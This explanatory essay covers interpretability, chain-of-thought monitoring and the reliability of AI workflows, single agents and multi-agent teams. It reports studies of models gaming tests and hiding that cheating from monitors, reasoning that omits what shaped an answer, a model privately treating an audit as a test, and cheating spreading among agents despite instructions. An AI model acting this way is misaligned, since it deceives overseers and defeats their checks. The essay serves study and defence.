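Readable design could make failures less frequent if developers find and repair bad mechanisms before release. Nobody has shown this for a language model in real use. A fair test would plant the same faults in a sparse and a dense model that use the same amount of compute to run, let auditors repair what they find, and count the failures that remain. Equal compute is important because a dense model that needs 100 times less compute to match a sparse model's ability could be made much more capable with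 the same compute, and would then make fewer ordinary mistakes.

For now, sparse models are probably more useful for studying dense models than for replacing them. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a translator between their internal states at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other type. They call these results preliminary.

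### Studying ordinary models after training

For years, many researchers thought it was hopeless to interpret the neurons of an ordinary network, because so many neurons responded to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network could store many more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Each combination can be treated as a direction in space. With 1,000 neurons, only 1,000 directions can be at exact right angles to one another, but far more can be nearly at right angles, so the network could fit in the extra concepts with some interference between them.

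To inspect a network, researchers train a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the first one's activity as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Ideally each entry, or feature, stands for one concept. These features are hard to check in an ordinary model because nobody knows what the correct ones are. Korznikov and colleagues therefore tested such tools on their own sparse model, where they knew which patterns the neurons added. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the sparse autoencoder's features scored 0.47 on average. A transcoder, which learns to imitate what a layer does instead of only reproducing its output, scored 0.71. A tool can therefore produce a tidy dictionary whose features differ considerably from the patterns the network's neurons add.

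In 2026 several groups returned to studying individual neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that plain neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as autoencoder features do. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative responses separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained.

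Cammarata attributes much of the earlier confusion to weak tools and poor network designs. Researchers had found almost no easily interpretable neurons in the last layer of the image model InceptionV1. After ordinary improvements to its design, with the same size and training data, at least 99% were easy to interpret. When a neuron seems to have a second function, it is often an extension of the first. For instance, a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

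Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how many weak responses the researcher includes and on what counts as one job. The essay presents its thesis as a working hypothesis, and Cammarata works for Goodfire, an interpretability company. But Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a compatible result at Anthropic by examining both what makes neurons respond and what they add to a model's output. One neuron responded to questions about a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron made the word "John" more likely. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases sampled.

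Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of them represent something related to the fact. Superposition may still occur elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the lists of numbers that pass between layers, where the need for compression is greater.

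The number of neurons that matter can also make a model hard to inspect. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, found that one model's prediction error rose by just 2.9% when it kept only the strongest 8% of neurons on each token in selected parts of the model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 models needed to stay within the same 2.9% limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 38% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. An inspector would therefore have far more to read in a large model, even if every neuron were clear.

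Researchers can test whether a component matters by changing it and seeing if the output changes. This is already useful for audits. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons helped an auditor discover behaviours that other researchers had deliberately trained into models. Although neurons are readable, they were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also found that most methods meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge appeared to hide it instead of removing it. A developer who tested only the model's answers might have believed that the knowledge was gone.

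*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to translate a model's internal states into ordinary text. One copy of the model describes an internal state, and another tries to reconstruct the state from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the state. But training does not directly reward descriptions that are true or clear to a human reader, so auditors have to check them by other means. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the translations showed that the model sometimes represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. Good behaviour in such a test is weaker evidence of how the model will behave in ordinary use.

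Interpretability mainly improves detection, but it also helps recovery by showing whether a repair removed the cause of a failure. The best evidence comes from trials in which auditors search for a harmful aim that someone else has planted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an automated trial of this kind, in which AI auditors with the translations did better than those without. However, planted aims may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident in training.

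Interpretability cannot yet show that a model contains nothing harmful. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey on whether understanding how models work makes them safer, concludes that it is unclear whether present methods are good enough for the failures that behavioural tests miss. It also lists false confidence from partial understanding among the risks. Two leading laboratories have lowered their near-term ambitions. Google DeepMind's team turned from complete reverse-engineering to practical problems (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). Anthropic's team made a similar change and now puts more work into monitoring models and investigating incidents (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026).

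### Readable parts and unreadable wholes

Even if Cammarata is right and people can describe nearly every neuron, they may still be unable to predict what the model will do. A four-row table completely describes a logic gate with two inputs and one output, but someone who knows this table still cannot predict what a chip with billions of gates will do. Engineers can understand chips because they designed them in levels, with gates forming adders and adders forming larger units, and documented each level, but a trained network comes with no such plan.

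Small errors in the descriptions also add up, as failures do in a system that needs all of its parts to work. If each description has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 12 behind one prediction are right is 54%, and for 100 descriptions it is 0.6%. This exaggerates the problem, because many of the errors would not affect the result, but it shows why accurate descriptions of the parts are not enough.

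A researcher at the Alignment Research Center gives the extreme example of deceptive alignment, the worry that a model might behave well during training while pursuing some other aim. No single neuron can be deceptive in this way, so someone who examined neurons one at a time would find each one harmless and might declare the model safe. The deception would lie in how the neurons work together. The researcher therefore wants to break a model into pieces that are both simple and independent, so that harmless pieces cannot combine to do harm. Rushby made a similar point about systems of verified components.

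Breaking a model down into features can also leave an inspector with more to read than the original parameters. In an analysis on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's website for interpretability research, researchers did this to a transformer and found that the feature-to-feature connections that improved its predictions outnumbered its parameters. They suspect that a better choice of features would reduce the number of connections.

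Some harmful structures might be impossible to find in a finished model. Most cryptographers believe people can scramble any program so that reading it reveals nothing beyond what running it would. If a model's weights were scrambled this way, studying them would be hopeless, so ARC hopes to watch training and record each structure as it forms. The finding that so many neurons are readable suggests that ordinary training does not scramble networks this thoroughly, but ARC wants methods that work even in the worst case. Its researcher admits they do not fully understand even one non-trivial example of the problem.

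Another hope is to replace neural networks with an intelligent program so elegant that people could read it. The essay *Glass box learners want to be black box*, which its author labels speculation, argues that such a program would not stay readable, because a short program can be intelligent only if it learns, and what it learns will be complicated. The essay also relies on Shane Legg's proof that a program able to learn to predict every sequence up to some level of complexity must have roughly that level of complexity itself. A perfectly compressed file looks like random noise, because any visible pattern would allow further compression. If learning is a kind of compression, what a very good learner stores may also come to look like noise.

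A commenter made the argument more concrete by asking whether the program's source code states that tyres are usually black. Code that includes every fact of this kind will be enormous. Otherwise, the program has to learn such facts from data, as Karpathy's 200-line program does.

This seems right about size but less convincing about opacity. Legg's theorem limits how short a capable predictor can be, but something long can still be readable, as an encyclopedia is. Trained networks also don't seem to be perfectly compressed, since their neurons would then look like noise. An inspector might therefore be able to look up particular facts in a learned system without reading all of it. The simple code would also be useful. Another commenter pointed out that a well-understood design can rule out some, but not all, kinds of failure.

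### Reasoning in readable text

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This helps because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in sequence before it produces the next token. It can take more steps by writing down an intermediate result and reading it back. To multiply 17 by 24, for example, it might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add them to get 408. When a model gets a wrong answer, an inspector can read such lines to find the mistaken step.

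The alternative is latent reasoning, in which the model feeds its internal list of numbers back into itself without first choosing a token. This can carry much more information, since a choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits, while a list of 4,000 16-bit numbers can carry up to 64,000. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained a small model this way in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). It did better on some logic problems than a model that reasoned in writing, and worse on school mathematics. An inspector would see only numbers and would again need interpretability tools.

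In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) gave two reasons why written reasoning can reveal a plan to do harm. When a task is hard enough, a model has to use the text as working memory, so at least some of the plan must appear there. On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. The first reason is much stronger, but it covers only harm that takes a lot of reasoning.

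*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) tested how much reading a model's written reasoning helps to catch cheating. A model had learned to cheat on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model caught 60% of the cheating when it saw only the first model's actions, and 95% when it also read the reasoning.

Written reasoning mainly helps people detect failures. It can also make failures less severe if a monitor reads it before the model acts and can stop the action. The saved text helps people work out afterwards what went wrong, but this makes failures less frequent only if developers use what they learn to fix the cause. To show any of these benefits, developers need to repeat Baker and colleagues' comparison on each new model, using failures whose causes they already know.

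A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions. When a model's answer showed that it had used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Using a hint takes little reasoning, so this result fits Korbak and colleagues' distinction. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They found that models have a small set of internal representations that they can put into words and reason with, and a much larger amount of automatic processing. If this explanation is right, even an honest account of what a model can report would leave out the automatic processing.

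A model's written reasoning can also drift away from ordinary language. Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers, whether or not a person could follow the steps. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way, the model's reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read. For R1, the company added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the model slightly less accurate. Rewarding a readable style is fairly harmless, but penalizing a model for writing about bad plans can backfire. Baker and colleagues found that a model trained under such a penalty could keep cheating but stop mentioning it. OpenAI therefore considers written reasoning useful now but too brittle to rely on fully.

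The newest measurements suggest that models' written reasoning is becoming a weaker source of evidence. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As models become able to do more between one word and the next, fewer tasks force them to write out their reasoning. Neither result means that the models are hiding anything.

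Suppose a model writes out the relevant reasoning in 80 of 100 harmful actions, and a monitor catches 95% of those but none of the rest. It misses 24. If a later model writes out the reasoning in only 50 cases, the same monitor misses 52 or 53. Adding a second monitor that reads internal states and catches half of what the first one misses would reduce the misses to 12 for the earlier model and about 26 for the later one. That would offset much of the loss, but more than twice as many harmful actions would still go undetected in the later model. Korbak and colleagues therefore advised developers to measure how well people can monitor each new model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to release the model.

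## AI workflows, single agents and teams of agents

Developers can build the same model into three kinds of system, and a monitor has different things to watch in each. Suppose a company wants AI to handle its suppliers' invoices. In a fixed workflow, ordinary code sets the steps and their order. A model reads the amount and bank account from each invoice, the code compares them with the company's records, and any mismatch goes to a clerk. A single agent gets a goal and some tools, and chooses its own steps. If it finds a mismatch, it might search old emails or write to the supplier. In a team, several agents divide the work and exchange messages or files.

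The workflow is the most legible because anyone who reads the code can list every route an invoice can take. The model inside each step is still opaque, though. With a single agent, people learn the route only from its log. With a team, they also need to know what messages the agents sent one another.

### Errors in long tasks

If a task takes 20 steps and each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). A 100-step task succeeds 37% of the time. If a check after every step catches and repairs 90% of errors, the failure rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%. The 20-step task then succeeds 98% of the time and the 100-step task 90%.

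A single check at the end can do almost as well. If the check rejects nine in ten failed runs of the 20-step task and the system starts again after each rejection, about 98% of the accepted results are right. But the system throws away one run in six, and this approach fails if a step, such as a payment, cannot be undone.

Engineers know a workflow's steps in advance, so they can build in checks before it runs. This is harder with an agent, but an agent can work around problems that would stop a workflow, such as an invoice in an unfamiliar format. An agent may therefore finish more tasks than a workflow, even if each of its steps is less reliable.

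The arithmetic also assumes that errors are independent. In a team, one agent's output is another's input, so an unchecked error can pass from agent to agent, as *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models how repetition makes this worse. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of adopting an error each time another agent mentions it. After three mentions the chance is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, and after six it is 74%. But all six mentions may come from the same source, in which case they are no better evidence than one.

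### How teams fail

Cemri and colleagues (2025) classified such failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* Human experts first studied 150 records of teams at work. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) reports that their agreement about what had gone wrong scored 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model then labelled more than 1,600 records from seven software frameworks. The classification has 14 kinds of failure in three groups. Some failures come from the system's design, for example when an agent ignores its instructions. Others arise between agents, for example when one disregards what another has found. The rest are failures of verification, for example when an agent approves a wrong result or stops too early.

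In an early version of the study, Cemri and colleagues tried clearer roles and better coordination, but these were not enough, according to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they also expected that better models would not be enough, because even organisations of capable people fail when badly structured.

Later work supports the emphasis on verification. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to three models on diagnostic tasks and found that verification failures strongly predicted that the whole task would fail. One model, Gemini-3-Flash, had consistently fewer failures and diagnosed more accurately, so better models also help. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two typical cases from forecasting. In one, agents criticised one another's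 answers until a minority with the right answer abandoned it. In the other, a chain of agents produced a confident forecast because the later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

### Teams compared with single agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether single agents do better than teams, which a list of the ways teams fail can't show. The tests used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. Single agents and teams had the same tools, instructions and total computation.

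| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Turns per task | Extra work from errors (single agent = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Separate agents whose answers are joined without comparison | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate with one another | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Agents under a coordinator that checks their work | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| A coordinator plus direct messages between agents | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

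These averages combine tasks with very different results. Single agents completed 35% of financial analysis tasks, while teams with a coordinator completed 63% because their agents could study a company's filings, operations and news coverage at the same time. On planning tasks in Minecraft, single agents completed 57% and the various teams only 17% to 35%. A single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

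The most reliable pattern was that extra agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks. If this still holds, teams should become useful for fewer tasks as models improve. But the teams shared a budget averaging only 4,800 tokens, and none had more than nine agents. Companies can give a team far more computation than one agent would use. Two of the six sets had only 20 tasks each.

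The last column of the table is an estimate, based on the agents' logs, of how much extra work errors caused as they spread, not a count of wrong results. Separate agents failed at 63% of tasks and single agents at 53%, so separate agents failed 1.2 times as often, even though their figure in the last column is 17.2. That figure is hard to interpret because Kim and colleagues recorded no coordination failures among the separate agents, which never communicated.

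The evidence that checking helps is clearer. Agents lost track of earlier information at a rate of 24.1% when they worked separately and 8.3% when a coordinator checked them. But letting the coordinator's agents message each other directly raised the rate of coordination failures from 1.8% to 12.4%, so more connections did not mean better checking.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026), the closest study with newer models, simulated groups of users who share something, such as a computing budget or a food order. In all four settings, groups did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about them. The study doesn't test the 45% threshold, because its users wanted different things, whereas the agents in Kim and colleagues' teams shared a goal.

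Different remedies worked in different settings. A team leader and clear priorities helped agents share a budget. For food orders, preventing agents from ordering until they had read their messages helped, in effect adding one step of a fixed workflow. Such research takes a lot of compute. Running the 74 test scenarios once with a team of Claude Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens, according to the full *Worse Together* paper.

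Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Agents work well when one uses another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear answer, but struggle when they must treat one another as equals with their own goals. In one experiment, each agent held private evidence for the right choice, while the evidence they all had favoured a wrong one. More capable models did better, according to the forum post *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, but the best groups chose correctly only about 85% of the time, less often than one agent with all the evidence.

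Teams do better at searching, where agents can work in parallel. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which 45 agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They found 266, while agents that worked separately on assigned sections found 21. The team used about four times as many tokens and searched more code, but within the assigned sections both methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The team missed nine of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found, so using both methods would find more flaws than using either alone.

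### Cheating that spreads

Agents in a team can also copy one another's misconduct. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this through 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and recorded the plan for each experiment in a project repository before running it. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. Their instructions forbade them to tailor code to the tests and told them to report any task they could not complete. An honest agent therefore had to fail the test or report the task, while a cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer.

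Most of the experiments used OpenAI's model gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a file that showed its teammates' earlier code and whether the automatic tests had accepted it. Only 4% of agents cheated when the file contained nothing but honest work, compared with 94% when it contained an accepted cheat.

In the first round, when the file was still empty and held no examples of cheating, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which explained that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty file and instructions without the sentence.

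Rejecting a cheat gave only partial protection. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an accepted cheat carried a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheat's author. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw one of these cheats in the file cheated too. Vaid suggests that the label acts as permission, which the fall in copying supports. But agents can also find a working method in the file and copy it even when it is labelled "rejected".

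Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among the other agents, 11% cheated in the first round afterwards and 30% did three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

Cheating could carry over to a new task. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Starting a new agent for each task may prevent much of the carry-over.

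Warnings worked best when they came early. In teams, 54 of 84 agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but only 18 of 84 did when an honest agent had posted a warning in the team chat. Once the file showed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning. In the networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without them.

These experiments show how quickly cheating can spread, but not how often it starts in ordinary work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every problem had a test that only a cheat could pass. Results also differed greatly between models. After a single accepted cheat, the share of gpt-4.1 agents that cheated rose from 9% to 86%, and the share of gpt-5.6-terra agents rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found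 an earlier Claude model more prone to copy cheats than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

Testing agents one at a time would miss most of this cheating. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise found that groups of agents drifted into conformity and something like collusion without being told to, and that safeguards on individual agents could not prevent it.

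### What large teams have achieved

Large teams of agents have nevertheless done difficult work. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux kernel. The project cost $20,000, and nobody actively intervened.

In August 2026, a team of agents completed the first full computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. According to Anthropic's technical account, people occasionally suggested priorities or encouraged the agents, but the only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that 1,000 agents later reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, using a third as many output tokens. One agent led the other 999, and they claimed tasks and left notes in a shared database.

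The agents had a head start, since they received a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the first proof. Anthropic, which sells the model, did not compare the team with a single agent. Still, the experiment shows that 1,000 agents can work together on a long task without a person directing them.

Like Vaid's teams, these agents could read one another's work, but they had a much better check on it. The proof assistant Lean rejects any proof with an invalid step, so a teammate's bad proof could not become an accepted example. An agent could still have cheated by assuming something false or by changing the theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the company ruled this out for the first proof by confirming that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms and that a separate program had matched its statement to the official one.

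Lean checks only the proof and cannot detect other harmful actions by an agent. Anthropic therefore ran each agent in an isolated environment without internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit in advance, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions. The isolation also prevented ordinary failures. When 100 agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs had to be stopped or restarted because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

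This kind of supervision suits tasks whose results a small, trusted program can check. Much office work can't be checked this way, and a company that rewards whatever passes a weak check would be closer to the situation in Vaid's experiments.

### Whether variety protects

When all the agents in a team run the same model, they share its weaknesses and tend to make the same choices at the same time. 冷眸 reports that agents built on one model crowded into the same options, causing congestion even though each choice was reasonable on its own.

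Using models from different companies helps only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design shared more errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies and designs. Combining the best models, which companies most want to use, may therefore help least.

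Mixing models can also bring weaker ones into a team. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research. Under a coordinator, mixed teams had a task completion rate that was on average 12.6 percentage points lower than that of teams using only the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated did 2 points better, mostly because of their stronger member.

Copies of one model do not share every weakness. Vaid's reviewer ran the same model as the agents that cheated, yet it recognised nearly every cheat. Giving a copy a different role can therefore provide some of the protection people hope to get from a different model. Vaid's results also suggest that adding a model like Claude Opus 5.5 could help, since it would report the faulty test and an early warning reduces copying. However, the experiments did not include such a mixed team.

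The same question arises for the methods developers use to make models safe. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that combining several methods adds little protection if they all fail under the same conditions.

Dung and Mai compared seven safety methods, including training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, debate between AIs in front of a human judge, and changing a model's internal representations. For each method, they asked which of seven general conditions could make it fail. One condition is that the method reduces performance so much that developers skip it. Another is that AI capabilities suddenly jump past the level at which the method works. They tentatively concluded that the methods share many of these weaknesses, though with notable differences.

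This was a theoretical analysis, so it gives no measured correlations. It also left out monitoring and safety testing, which may fail for other reasons. But it can help developers choose methods. Suppose a developer's main method fails in 10% of cases and they can add one more. Method B fails in 5% of cases, all of which the main method also fails in. Method C fails in 20% of cases, independently of the main method. Both methods would fail in 5% of cases with B and 2% with C, so C is the better addition even though it fails more often on its own.

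### Choosing a system to approve payments

Suppose the company receives 10,000 invoices a month, worth $2,000 on average, and wants AI to approve them. The numbers in this comparison are invented, because Kim and colleagues did not test fixed workflows and a company would have to measure its own error rates.

| | Fixed workflow | Single agent | Team of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 18 wrong payments a month | 30 a month | 20 in most months, but 520 in one month out of 25 |
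| Severity | A coding mistake can affect every invoice of one kind | A convincing email can persuade the agent to pay into a fraudster's account | One bad shortcut can spread to every agent |
| Detection | Every payment leaves the same short record | Auditors have to follow a different log each time | Auditors also have to read the agents' messages |
| Recovery | Engineers correct the code and rerun the affected invoices | Engineers change the instructions and test whether the agent follows them | Engineers also have to remove the shortcut from shared notes |

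The workflow approves 8,000 invoices itself and gets 0.1% wrong, or eight payments. It passes the other 2,000 to clerks, who get 0.5% wrong, or ten, for a total of 18. The single agent handles all 10,000 and gets 0.3% wrong, or 30. The team's agents check one another, so they get only 0.2% wrong, or 20, in an ordinary month. But once in 25 months an approved shortcut, such as skipping the check of a supplier's bank account, spreads through the team and causes 500 more wrong payments. That raises the team's average to 40 a month, the worst of the three, although the team would look better than the single agent for about two years at a time.

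The workflow's advantage depends on most invoices fitting its rules. If 8,000 of the 10,000 went to clerks instead of 2,000, the workflow and the clerks would together make 42 wrong payments a month, more than the single agent would.

Auditing a sample works well against a spreading shortcut but poorly against scattered errors. If 0.2% of payments are wrong, an auditor who checks 200 a month has a 33% chance of seeing at least one error. In the bad month, when the shortcut has spread, 26 of each day's 500 payments are wrong. An auditor who checks ten a day then has just over a 40% chance of seeing an error in a day, and about an 80% chance within three days.

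Three days is too late if the money leaves immediately, since a bank transfer to a fraudster is hard to get back. But suppliers often wait 30 days for payment, so the company could hold each approved payment for three days at almost no cost. Whichever arrangement the company chooses, the hold would give it time to stop a wrongly approved payment before the money is lost.

The best choice for this company is probably the workflow, with a single agent to investigate the 2,000 mismatches. The agent could search emails and recommend what to do, but a clerk would make the decision. Ordinary code would block payments to any bank account not on file, and a clerk would confirm each change of account by phoning a number the company already had. With these checks, a fraudulent email could mislead the agent without causing a payment.

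A team of agents adds little to approving invoices, since each approval is a short task whose steps depend on one another. A team would be more useful for searching several years of past payments for duplicates and overcharges, because the agents could divide the work. They would need only a copy of the records and no access to the bank account.
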